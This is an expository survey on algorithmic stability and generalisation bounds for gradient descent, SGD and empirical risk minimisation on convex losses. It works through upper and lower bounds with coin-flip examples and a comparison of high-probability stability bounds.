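# Algorithmic stability and the generalisation of gradient descent: upper and lower bounds for convex losses

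## What is being bounded, and what would make a bound tight?

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one of its training examples changes its output only a little, and stable algorithms do about as well on new data as on their training data. The idea goes back to Rogers and Wagner (1978) and Devroye and Wagner (1979). Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced uniform stability, the version that most of the theory now uses. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) applied it to stochastic gradient descent, and a large literature followed.

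An upper bound guarantees that an algorithm's error never exceeds a certain formula in the number of examples n, the number of steps T and the step size η. A lower bound shows that, on some specific problem, the error is at least a certain size. If the two agree up to a constant factor, the upper bound is tight and only its constant can be improved. But "error" can mean several different quantities, so two theorems can appear to match when they bound different ones.

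### Learning from a sample

Suppose a learner predicts a number y from a vector of measurements x using a linear rule w·x, where w is the parameter vector. One way to score a prediction is the absolute loss, f(w, z) = |w·x − y|, where z = (x, y) is an example. The learner has a sample S of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and must pick w from the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions.

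In the simplest version of this problem, x is always 1 and y is a coin flip that takes the value +1 or −1. The parameter w is then a single number between −1 and 1, and on that interval |w − y| equals 1 − yw, which is a straight line in w. Let μ be the true mean of y and ȳ its average in the sample.

- The population risk F(w) is the expected loss of w on a fresh example from D. For the coin it is 1 − μw.
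- The empirical risk F_S(w) is the average loss of w on the n training examples. For the coin it is 1 − ȳw.
- The generalisation gap is F(w_S) − F_S(w_S), where w_S is the algorithm's output.
- The excess risk is F(w_S) minus the smallest population risk in the domain.
- The optimisation error is F_S(w_S) minus the smallest empirical risk in the domain.

A parameter with optimisation error zero is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM, and a parameter within ε of the minimum is an ε-ERM.

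Suppose a coin lands on +1 with probability 0.49, so that μ = −0.02, and 52 of 100 tosses come up +1. Then ȳ = 0.04 and the ERM is w = 1, with empirical risk 0.96 and population risk 1.02. The best parameter is w = −1, with population risk 0.98. The gap is therefore 0.06, the excess risk is 0.04 and the optimisation error is zero. A learner can compute the empirical risk but not the gap or the excess risk, since both depend on D, so theorems about these two quantities are useful.

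### Assumptions on the loss

Throughout, each example's loss is convex in w, meaning that at every w there is a vector g, called a subgradient, with f(v, z) ≥ f(w, z) + g·(v − w) for all v. Where the loss has a gradient, g is that gradient, and at a kink there are several subgradients. Three further conditions come up often.

A loss is L-Lipschitz if its subgradients have length at most L, so that |f(w, z) − f(v, z)| ≤ L‖w − v‖. The absolute loss is 1-Lipschitz when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes at rate at most β, so that ‖∇f(w, z) − ∇f(v, z)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖. The logistic loss, which is standard for yes-or-no prediction, is smooth with β = 1/4 when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The absolute loss and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) are not smooth for any β, because their slopes jump at a kink. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as the parabola (λ/2)‖w‖², so that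 (λ/2)‖v − w‖² can be added to the right-hand side of the convexity inequality. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss makes it λ-strongly convex.

Stochastic convex optimisation is the learning problem with convex, Lipschitz losses over a bounded domain. An L-Lipschitz loss varies by at most 2L over the unit ball, so any bound of 2L or more is vacuous.

The Lipschitz condition is close to necessary. In *Distribution Free M-Estimation*, Areces and Duchi (2025) study when a learner can drive the excess risk to zero uniformly over all distributions. On a closed and bounded domain, apart from trivial cases, the losses must share a Lipschitz constant on each closed and bounded subset of the interior. The domain's boundedness also matters, since their negative results for unbounded domains cover even the absolute loss |w − z| on the whole real line.

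### Gradient descent and its optimisation error

Projected gradient descent (GD) starts at w_0 = 0 and repeats

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η g_t), where g_t is a subgradient of F_S at w_t

and Π moves a point that has left the unit ball to the nearest point inside it. Each step costs n gradients, one for every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces g_t with a subgradient of the loss on a single example z_i, with the index i drawn at random from 1 to n:

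w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η g_t), where g_t is a subgradient of f(·, z_i) at w_t.

Some versions of SGD draw a random index at each step, and others go through the examples in a fixed order, making one pass every n steps. Both algorithms commonly output the average of their iterates.

How well does GD minimise the empirical risk? The classical argument takes a few lines, and Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, gives it in full. Let w* be a minimiser of F_S. Convexity gives F_S(w_t) − F_S(w*) ≤ g_t·(w_t − w*). Expanding the square ‖w_t − ηg_t − w*‖², and using the fact that projection never takes a point further from w*, gives

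g_t·(w_t − w*) ≤ (‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖²)/(2η) + ηL²/2.

Now sum over t from 0 to T − 1. The squared distances cancel in pairs and leave at most the initial one, which is no more than 1. Dividing by T, and using convexity once more to pass to the average iterate, yields

optimisation error ≤ 1/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

The same calculation holds in expectation for SGD with fresh random indices, because the gradient of a randomly chosen example equals the full gradient on average. The best step size, η = 1/(L√T), makes the error at most L/√T. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about L²/ε² steps in any dimension. This bound still stands, and *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) states the worst-case error as exactly of order η + 1/(ηT).

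Smoothness removes the η term. As GD approaches an interior minimum of a smooth function, the gradients shrink, so the steps shorten even though η is fixed. For projected GD with η = 1/β, Bubeck's theorem bounds the last iterate's error on the unit ball by (3β + L)/T. A β-smooth function is also (1/η)-smooth for every η ≤ 1/β, so the theorem covers smaller steps too, with an error of order 1/(ηT).

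### From the gap to the excess risk

The optimisation error concerns the training data only. To get from there to new data, add and subtract. Let w_S be the output, ŵ an ERM, and w° the minimiser of the population risk. Then

F(w_S) − F(w°) = [F(w_S) − F_S(w_S)] + [F_S(w_S) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F(w°)].

The brackets hold the generalisation gap, the optimisation error and a comparison term. For the 100 coin tosses above the sum reads 0.04 = 0.06 + 0 − 0.02. The comparison term is at most zero in expectation. Since ŵ minimises the empirical risk, F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w°), and since w° does not depend on the sample, the expected value of F_S(w°) is F(w°). Hence

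expected excess risk ≤ expected generalisation gap + expected optimisation error.

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, derive the inequality in this form. The comparison term can be positive on an unlucky sample, but Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, show that with probability 1 − θ it is at most L√(2 log(1/θ)/n) on the unit ball.

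Stability enters as a way to control the gap. Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in one example. An algorithm A has uniform stability γ if, for every such pair and every test point z,

E[f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z)] ≤ γ,

where the expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, if it makes any. Its argument stability is the largest expected distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over all such pairs. For SGD one measures that distance with the same random indices in both runs, so that only the replaced example can make them differ. An L-Lipschitz loss changes by at most L times the distance between two parameters, so γ is at most L times the argument stability. Most proofs about gradient methods bound the distance between parameters and then use this inequality.

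The expected generalisation gap is at most γ, so the expected excess risk is at most γ plus the expected optimisation error. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, credit the bound on the gap to Bousquet and Elisseeff, and the next section gives the proof.

The coin is simple enough to carry this through by hand. The gradient of the empirical risk is −ȳ everywhere, so each step of GD adds ηȳ, and after T steps the last iterate is ηTȳ, cut off at −1 and 1. Replacing one toss changes ȳ by at most 2/n. That moves the output by at most 2ηT/n, and since L = 1 the uniform stability is at most 2ηT/n. The optimisation error is |ȳ|(1 − ηT|ȳ|) until the cut-off takes effect and zero afterwards, so it never exceeds 1/(4ηT). In total,

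expected excess risk ≤ 2ηT/n + 1/(4ηT).

Longer training lowers the optimisation error and raises the bound on the gap. For every coin, their sum is smallest at ηT = √(n/8), where it equals √(2/n). Most of the bounds for GD and SGD have a similar trade-off, though the stability term is often much harder to work out.

### What a lower bound asserts

An upper bound on excess risk must hold for every loss in the class and every distribution. To prove a lower bound for a particular algorithm, it is enough to find one loss and one distribution on which that algorithm does badly, and this pair may change with n, T and η. The bad problem may also need many dimensions. For example, the lower bounds of Bassily and colleagues for non-smooth losses use a problem with d ≥ min(T, 1/η²).

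A lower bound of order 1/√n does not mean that every problem is that hard. For a coin with μ = 0.1 and n = 2,000, the ERM picks the wrong sign with probability at most e^(−nμ²/2), which is about 0.00005, and a wrong sign gives an excess risk of 2μ = 0.2. The expected excess risk is therefore below 0.00001, compared with 1/√n = 0.022. The rate stays at 1/√n only when μ is itself of order 1/√n, which means the coin must get closer to fair as n grows.

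*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) works out this contrast for linear objectives with Gaussian data. If the unknown mean can be anything, the best possible worst-case excess risk is of order 1/√n, with a constant that depends on the shape of the domain. Restricting the mean to within a distance proportional to 1/√n of one fixed value makes the rate itself depend on the domain's shape near the optimum, and it can be 1/√n, 1/n or 1/n².

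One can also ask about all algorithms at once. The minimax excess risk is the worst-case expected excess risk of the best algorithm:

M_n = inf over algorithms, sup over losses and distributions, of E[F(A(S))] − min F.

The order of the two operations matters because, as Duchi points out in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Optimization*, for any single fixed function a trivial procedure that always returns that function's minimiser has zero excess risk. Taking the supremum over functions for each procedure rules this out.

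### Why nothing beats 1/√n

For convex L-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, M_n is of order L/√n. This rate is optimal because the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant. Bassily and colleagues trace this result to Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 book.

Two biased coins are enough to prove the lower bound. Let the loss be f(w, z) = −Lzw, with z = ±1 and w in [−1, 1]. (In higher dimensions, let w be the first coordinate.) The probability that z = +1 is (1 + δ)/2 under the distribution P₊ and (1 − δ)/2 under P₋. The population risks are then −Lδw and +Lδw, minimised at w = +1 and w = −1 respectively. A learner who outputs w has excess risk Lδ(1 − w) under P₊ and Lδ(1 + w) under P₋. These sum to 2Lδ for every w, so any output has excess risk at least Lδ under one of the two distributions. To do better, the learner has to work out from the sample which distribution it came from.

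For small δ the sample does not contain that information. Let TV be the total variation distance between the distributions of n tosses in the two worlds, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. The average of the two expected excess risks is at least Lδ(1 − TV), so one of them is at least that large. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that simply adds up over independent tosses. Each toss contributes δ log((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)), which is at most 3δ² when δ ≤ 4/5, so KL ≤ 3nδ². Choosing δ = 1/√(6n) makes TV at most 1/2, and

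M_n ≥ Lδ/2 = L/(2√6 √n) ≈ 0.2 L/√n.

Duchi obtains half this constant with a slightly different argument, based on a hypothesis test, and compares it with the upper bound of L/√n that stochastic subgradient steps attain. With L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the best guarantee that holds for all problems therefore lies between 0.002 and 0.01.

Linear losses have constant gradients, so they are β-smooth for every β, and the argument applies unchanged to smooth losses. Chen and colleagues prove a version for convex β-smooth losses without a fixed Lipschitz constant. They use a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and linear further out, and again find 1/√n. The argument does not apply to strongly convex losses, because a linear loss has no curvature.

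### Three things that can be tight

A bound can be tight for an algorithm's stability, its generalisation gap, or its excess risk. The expected gap is at most γ, so an algorithm with a large expected gap on some problem must be unstable, but an unstable algorithm may still have a small gap. If the excess risk is large, then the gap or the optimisation error must be large, but the gap can be large even when the excess risk is zero.

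The ERM for the coin already gives different values for all three quantities. Let n be odd. If the sample has one more +1 than −1, replacing a single +1 with −1 flips the output from 1 to −1 and changes the loss at a test point by 2. So γ = 2, the full range of the loss, however large n is. The expected gap is at most the expected distance between ȳ and μ, which is no more than 1/√n. When the coin is fair, the expected gap is about 0.8/√n, while the excess risk is exactly zero because every parameter has the same population risk.

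*Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) shows that the same split occurs for GD on a computer that rounds each update to a multiple of some Δ, so it is not specific to jumpy rules like the ERM. The example uses the one-dimensional loss −zLw, with z equal to 0 or 1, and no projection. The update before rounding is ηL times the fraction of ones in the sample. If that number is just at a rounding threshold, replacing one example can push every update to the next multiple of Δ, and after T steps the two runs are ΔT apart. The uniform stability is therefore at least of order ΔLT, however large n is. But a random sample lands on the threshold with probability only of order 1/√n. For two-valued data the generalisation gap is at most 2ηL²T/√n, a bound that no proof through uniform stability could give, and a matching example shows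 that its dependence on T and n is tight.

For exact GD on non-smooth losses, the argument stability has been known up to constants since 2020, when Bassily and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of order η√T + ηT/n for L = 1. Adding the optimisation error 1/(ηT) to this upper bound gives an upper bound on the excess risk, which Burla and Livni compare with the available lower bounds. While ηT is below √n, the term ηT/n is smaller than 1/(ηT), and the upper and lower bounds on the excess risk agree at η√T + 1/(ηT). For larger ηT, the upper bound still contains ηT/n, but the lower bound that Burla and Livni prove has √(ηT/n^1.5) in its place. With 10,000 examples and ηT = 10,000, the upper bound is of order 1 and so vacuous, while the lower bound is of order 0.1.

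## How much generalisation does uniform stability guarantee by itself?

The excess-risk bounds for gradient descent above rest on the claim that a γ-uniformly stable algorithm has an expected generalisation gap of at most γ. This holds for every algorithm and every loss, convex or not. But it bounds only the average gap over all samples, and a learner has just one sample. A bound that holds for all but a small fraction δ of samples is more useful. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the first general bound of this kind in 2002, and the best one dates from August 2026.

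### The expected gap

Draw a sample S = (z_1, …, z_n) and, for each i, one further independent example z_i′. Let S^(i) be the sample S with z_i′ in place of z_i. The population risk of A(S) is its expected loss on an example outside the sample, and z_i′ is such an example, so

E F(A(S)) = E f(A(S), z_i′) = E f(A(S^(i)), z_i).

The last step holds because z_i and z_i′ are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchanging their names changes no expectation, and it turns S into S^(i). Averaging over i and subtracting the expected empirical risk gives

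E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[f(A(S^(i)), z_i) − f(A(S), z_i)].

Each term on the right is the difference between the losses at z_i of two outputs whose training samples differ in one example. Uniform stability implies that each term lies between −γ and γ, so the average does too.

The 2002 bound on the expected gap is the smallest possible in terms of γ, including its constant. Suppose the data distribution never produces the same example twice, and a learner's loss is M/2 − γ at each training example and M/2 everywhere else. Replacing one training example changes the loss at two points, by γ each, so the learner is γ-uniformly stable. For every sample, its empirical risk is M/2 − γ and its population risk is M/2, so its gap is exactly γ.

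### Bounds that hold for almost every sample

A gap of +0.5 on half of all samples and −0.5 on the other half has expectation zero. Because the gap can be negative, Markov's inequality, the usual way to get a probability bound from an expectation, does not apply to it directly.

In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) give a practical reason to want a bound that grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks. People run an algorithm with many settings and keep the output with the lowest empirical risk, so they need a guarantee that covers all the runs. For 1,000 settings and a total failure probability of 0.01, each run may fail with probability only 0.00001. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.00001 multiplies a bound proportional to 1/δ by 1,000, but multiplies one proportional to log(1/δ) by only 2.5.

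From here on the loss takes values in [0, M]. Every high-probability bound below has a stability term, which depends on γ, and a sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n). The sampling term is unavoidable, because even a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same parameter has an empirical risk that fluctuates by this much. (For a randomised algorithm, the bounds apply to the loss averaged over the algorithm's own random choices.)

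Bousquet and Elisseeff derived their 2002 bound from McDiarmid's inequality. If changing any one of n independent variables moves a function by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function exceeds its expectation by at most c√(n log(1/δ)/2). Replacing one example moves the population risk of the output by at most γ and its empirical risk by at most γ + M/n, so the difference between the two risks moves by at most c = 2γ + M/n. The stability term in the bound is therefore of order γ√(n log(1/δ)).

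Because of the factor √n, the bound is vacuous once γ reaches M/√n. Feldman and Vondrák point out that regularised empirical risk minimisation and gradient descent on smooth losses achieve their best expected risk at this level of stability. High-probability bounds for both methods remained an open problem.

In 2018, Feldman and Vondrak used a technique from differential privacy to reduce the stability term to √(γM log(1/δ)). They considered many independent copies of the learning problem and bounded the expected largest generalisation gap among them. A randomised rule that picks a copy with a nearly maximal gap is itself stable, so the expectation bound applies to the copy it picks.

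Their 2019 paper gives a shorter proof of the same result. The proof splits the sample into blocks of n′ examples, so the gap on the whole sample is the average of the gaps on the blocks. With all other blocks held fixed, A is a γ-stable algorithm on n′ examples, so the 2002 argument bounds each block's gap by (γ√n′ + M/√n′)√log(1/δ), up to a constant. Averaging over the blocks does not weaken this bound. The best choice, n′ = M/γ, gives 2√(γM log(1/δ)).

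Feldman and Vondrák also shrank the range of the loss. They subtracted its mean and clamped the values that were still far from zero, in a way that preserved both the stability and the zero mean. Alternating the two reductions gave a stability term of γ log n log(n/δ). The factor log n comes from the recursion, which has about log n levels.

### Reducing the gap to a sum

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved the stability term to γ log n log(1/δ) with a much shorter proof. They began by removing the learning algorithm from the problem. For each i, let

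g_i = E[F(A(S^(i))) − f(A(S^(i)), z_i)],

where the expectation is over the replacement z_i′ alone. This is the difference between the population risk and the loss on z_i, for an output that did not have z_i in its training sample. It has three useful properties.

- Averaging g_i over z_i, with the other examples held fixed, gives zero, since z_i is a fresh example for A(S^(i)).
- Replacing any other example z_j moves g_i by at most 2γ, that is, γ for the population risk and γ for the loss on z_i.
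- The size of g_i never exceeds M.

Replacing A(S) with A(S^(i)) also changes each of the two losses by at most γ, so the generalisation gap differs from the average of g_1, …, g_n by at most 2γ. It remains to determine how large a sum of n such variables can be, which is a question in probability theory.

The variables are nearly uncorrelated. Averaging over z_i cancels g_i, so only the part of g_j that varies with z_i can contribute to E[g_i g_j], and that part is at most 2γ. The same holds with i and j exchanged. Hence |E[g_i g_j]| ≤ 4γ², and the second moment of the sum is at most nM² + 4γ²n². Dividing by n and adding the 2γ from the reduction yields

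√E[gap²] ≤ 2γ + √(4γ² + M²/n).

Feldman and Vondrak proved a bound of this order in 2018, and it is optimal up to constants. Each g_i fluctuates by about γ√n as the other examples vary. The 2002 argument is loose because, as Bousquet and colleagues observe, it would give the same result if these fluctuations were identical for all i, in which case the sum would reach γn√n.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a second-moment bound into a tail bound, but with a factor of 1/√δ. Getting log(1/δ) instead requires higher moments. Let ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e‖X‖_p with probability at most e^(−p), so a bound on ‖X‖_p at p = log(1/δ) also bounds |X|, up to the factor e, with probability at least 1 − δ. If ‖X‖_p grows like √p, X has a Gaussian tail, and if it grows like p, X has a heavier, exponential tail.

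For the higher moments, Bousquet and colleagues grouped the examples into nested blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, then averaged out the dependence of g_i on the other examples one scale at a time. Going from blocks of size 2^l to blocks of size 2^(l+1) averages out 2^l more examples, and McDiarmid's inequality limits the change in g_i to order γ√(p2^l). Within a block of 2^l indices, these changes are independent once the examples outside the block are fixed, so their sum grows only by a factor of √(p2^l), to order pγ2^l. Summing over the n/2^l blocks gives pγn at each scale.

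The factor 2^l cancels, so every scale contributes the same amount. There are log₂ n scales (14 for n = 10,000, rounding up), so the total is of order pγn log n.

### Removing the logarithm

Bousquet and colleagues also built variables with the required centring and sensitivity whose sum has a p-th moment of order pγn + M√(pn) for p up to n. The factor log n was thus the only gap in their moment inequality, and they asked whether it could go. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it in August 2026. They proved that for every p ≥ 2

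‖gap‖_p ≤ 33pγ + M√(2p/n),

which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of order γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n). At γ = M/√n this is within a factor √log(1/δ) of the fluctuation of a learner that ignores its data.

Their proof starts by splitting each g_i into its average given z_i alone and a remainder h_i. The averages are independent, have mean zero and never exceed M, so their sum contributes the ordinary sampling term M√(2pn). The remainder h_i has mean zero given z_i, and also given all the examples other than z_i. Such functions, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen call doubly centred, contain only interactions between examples.

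The main step treats the special case in which every example is a fair random sign ε_i = ±1, so that a sample is a corner of the n-dimensional cube (the Rademacher cube, after the name for such signs). Double centring then forces h_i to equal ε_i q_i, where q_i depends only on the other signs and averages to zero. Let H be the sum of the h_i, and let b be the most that changing another sign can move h_i. If the expectation of e^(t|H|) stays below a fixed constant for t of order 1/(nb), then ‖H‖_p is at most of order pnb, which is the bound wanted. A short inequality, e^x ≤ √(1 + 2x)·e^(4x²) for |x| ≤ 1/4, and standard concentration results reduce this to showing that

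E ∏_i (1 + ε_i a_i(ε))

stays below a constant in every dimension. Here a_i = ±2t q_i is a small number that does not depend on ε_i.

This expectation equals the average number of fixed points of a random map. Let U_1, …, U_n be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The map sends each corner x to the corner whose i-th sign is +1 if U_i ≤ a_i(x) and −1 otherwise. It fixes x with probability ∏_i (1 + x_i a_i(x))/2, and summing these probabilities over all 2^n corners gives the expectation.

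We still need to show that fixed points are rare. If x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s signs, then y can be a fixed point only if U_i falls between a_i(x) and a_i(y) for each flipped sign i. Since a_i does not depend on the i-th sign, these two values differ by at most a constant times (s − 1)/n. When s = 1 they are equal, so two neighbouring corners are never both fixed. For larger s, the probability that y is also fixed falls fast enough to outweigh the growing number of choices for y. Given one fixed point, the expected number of others is below 1.7 in every dimension, so the map has fewer than 6.5 fixed points on average. The calculation handles interactions of all sizes together, so it needs no sum over scales.

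To extend the argument from signs to arbitrary data, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen draw a second, independent copy of the whole sample and pair up the examples. A fair coin ε_i then decides which member of the i-th pair enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coins are random, and the sum is a function on the cube. The new functions need not average to zero given ε_i, so the proof subtracts their averages and bounds that correction separately with McDiarmid's inequality. The correction adds only another term of order pnb.

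In November 2026 the same two mathematicians published a more general theorem, with a different proof, in *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026). It covers functions with values in a Hilbert space (a vector space with an inner product, possibly infinite-dimensional), so it applies to gradients as well as losses. It also allows the sensitivity to differ between positions in the sample. If replacing the j-th example can change the loss by γ_j, the bound uses the root mean square of the γ_j instead of their maximum. For example, if ten of 10,000 positions have γ_j = 0.1 and the rest have γ_j = 0.001, the maximum is 0.1 but the root mean square is 0.0033. The sampling term also improves, because the variance of the output's loss replaces M², with an added smaller term of order M log(1/δ)/n. This improvement is one ingredient of faster excess-risk rates under curvature.

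### One example through all the bounds

With n = 10,000, M = 1, γ = 1/√n = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and all constants dropped, the sampling term is 0.021 in every case.

| Bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γM log(1/δ)) | 0.21 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.3 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.42 |
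| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.046 |

The 2002 and 2019 bounds are vacuous here, and the 2018 bound is tighter than both of its immediate successors. With γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues becomes smaller than the 2018 bound only at about 700,000 examples. The log-free bound supersedes all four. It implies the 2018 bound up to a constant, because the generalisation gap is also at most M, and the smaller of M and γ log(1/δ) never exceeds √(γM log(1/δ)).

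With the constants that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in August, their bound is about 6 in this example, and it drops below 1 only when γ is less than about 0.0015. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the second-moment bound above with every constant included, gives 0.42. The log-free theorem's stability term is smaller than the Chebyshev bound only when δ is below about 0.00001. The memorising learner has a gap of 0.01 on every sample, so the largest gap that a 0.01-stable algorithm can exceed on 1% of samples is between 0.01 and 0.42.

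### The matching lower tail

The memorising learner shows that the bound γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) must include γ, and the learner that ignores its data shows that it must include the sampling term. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that some uniformly stable algorithm has a generalisation gap of at least order γ + M/√n with constant probability. This leaves open whether γ needs the factor log(1/δ).

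This factor does appear with the variables that Bousquet and colleagues built. Let the examples z_i be random signs with sum T, and let g_i be M z_i plus γ z_i times the sum of the other signs. The g_i then add up to MT + γ(T² − n). Since T reaches order √(np) with probability about e^(−p), up to a constant in the exponent, this total reaches order γnp. But a single g_i can be as large as γn, which is 100 in the example above, so no learner with losses between 0 and 1 produces these variables.

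*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why clipping does not fix the construction. Suppose a learner's loss at a test sign x is M/2 − γTx/2, where T is the sum of the n training signs. Replacing one example changes T by at most 2, so it changes the loss by at most γ. The population risk is M/2 and the empirical risk is M/2 − γT²/(2n), so the gap is γT²/(2n). When |T| = √(np), the gap is γp/2, as desired.

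However, the loss stays in [0, M] only while γ|T| ≤ M, that is, while p ≤ M²/(γ²n). For larger p, we must clip the slope at M/2, which reduces the gap to M√(p/n)/2, the same order as the sampling term. This threshold is also where γp overtakes M√(p/n), so clipping starts just as γp would begin to dominate the tail. In the running example, the threshold is p = 1. At δ = 0.01, where p = 4.6, clipping cuts the gap from 0.023 to 0.011.

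The gap of this learner is the slope of its loss multiplied by the average sign in the sample. In the quadratic construction, the slope is of order γ√(np) and the average sign is of order √(p/n), so the gap is of order γp. Dewasurendra obtains a gap of the same order with a slope of order γp and an average sign of at least 1/4. A slope of this size keeps the loss within its range for every p up to M/γ, where the gap is already of order M.

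The average of n independent random signs is at least 1/4 with some tiny probability q, at most e^(−n/32). Dewasurendra therefore gives every example a vector of about e^(−p/2)/q independent signs, called features, so that with probability about e^(−p/2) at least one feature averages 1/4 or more over the n examples. Which feature does so depends on the sample, and the learner has to respond to it without losing stability.

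It does so with a ramp. Feature j has weight zero until its sum over the sample comes close to n/4. From there the weight rises by γ/2 for each unit of the sum, and it stops at a cap of γp/16. Replacing one example changes every sum by at most 2 and so every weight by at most γ, no matter how many features there are. The loss then uses only the extremes of the weighted features, through

max_j a_j x_j − max_j (−a_j x_j),

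where a_j is the weight and x_j the sign of feature j in the test example. A maximum moves by no more than the largest change among its entries, so the loss stays stable, and its size depends on the largest weight alone. The expression also changes sign when x does, which keeps the population risk at exactly M/2 for every sample. The empirical risk is lower, because the feature with the large weight is mostly +1 in the training data.

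A single ramp height serves a single value of p. Dewasurendra uses groups of features with caps γ, 4γ, 16γ and so on. When a feature in one group reaches its cap, the groups with lower caps contribute at most a quarter as much, too little to reverse the effect, and the groups with higher caps are almost certainly inactive. A memorising component and an independent random sign supply the remaining terms. The result is that, for every large enough n and every γ ≤ M, there is one distribution and one deterministic γ-stable algorithm for which

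P(gap ≥ c′ min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p) for every p from 1 to cn,

where c and c′ are universal constants.

The drawback is that the construction needs many features, more than 10^130 in the running example. Dewasurendra shows that any construction with independent thresholds of this kind needs exponentially many features, but leaves open whether some other mechanism could use fewer.

The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gives another learner with the same tail, for every n and every p ≥ 1, with c′ = 1/256. Its features are only pairwise independent, which is enough for the argument and keeps the number of possible examples to at most 2^n. Together with the upper bound, this construction implies that the largest p-th moment of the gap, over all deterministic γ-stable algorithms with losses in [0, M], is min{M, γp + M√(p/n)} up to universal constant factors.

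### What the match means for an optimiser

A typical stability analysis of an optimiser bounds γ, then inserts γ and M into one of the general theorems above. The second step cannot now be improved by more than a constant factor. A sharper bound for a particular optimiser has to use some other property of the algorithm or the data. Dewasurendra's candidates include curvature, data-dependent stability and the algorithm's randomness. For instance, Shin and Park's bound for rounded gradient descent depends on how rarely a random sample lands on a rounding threshold.

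The lower bounds come from learners designed to have a bad tail. These learners choose among exponentially many features by a rule that no one would use in practice. Neither construction shows that gradient descent on a convex loss ever has a gap of order γ log(1/δ). Dewasurendra acknowledges that convex optimisation may produce smaller tails.

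## When does minimising the empirical risk generalise?

An exact empirical risk minimiser has no optimisation error, so its expected excess risk is at most its expected generalisation gap. If the loss is strongly convex, the minimiser is stable and the gap is small. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, some minimisers can have an excess risk that stays constant as n grows, when the dimension grows in proportion to n. In February 2026 Burla and Livni showed that this can be true of all minimisers.

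### Strong convexity makes the minimiser stable

Let every example's loss be L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex. Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in one place, where S has the example z and S′ has z′, and let w and w′ minimise F_S and F_S′. A λ-strongly convex function rises from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola, so

F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² and F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖².

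Add the two inequalities. The n − 1 shared examples cancel on the left, which leaves

(1/n)[f(w′, z) − f(w, z) + f(w, z′) − f(w′, z′)] ≥ λ‖w − w′‖².

The bracket contains two differences, one at z and one at z′, and each is at most L‖w − w′‖. The left side is therefore at most (2L/n)‖w − w′‖, and dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn), hence γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Some papers state 4L²/(λn), which follows from using the growth of F_S alone. Either way, the expected excess risk is of order L²/(λn). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen trace this rate to a 2009 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors, and their own November paper proves that it holds with high probability, without the log n factor of earlier versions.

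Most convex losses in use are not strongly convex, but we can add the regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖² to the empirical risk and minimise the sum. The regulariser is the same for both samples, so it cancels along with the shared examples, and L is still the Lipschitz constant of the original loss. The coin from the first section, with loss 1 − yw, shows that the constant 2 cannot be reduced. Its regularised minimiser is ȳ/λ, cut off at −1 and 1, and replacing one toss with the opposite outcome moves it by exactly 2/(λn) if neither the old nor the new minimiser is cut off.

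The cost of regularising is that we no longer minimise the empirical risk itself. But the regulariser is never larger than λ/2 on the unit ball, so the regularised minimiser has an optimisation error of at most λ/2. Therefore

expected excess risk ≤ 2L²/(λn) + λ/2.

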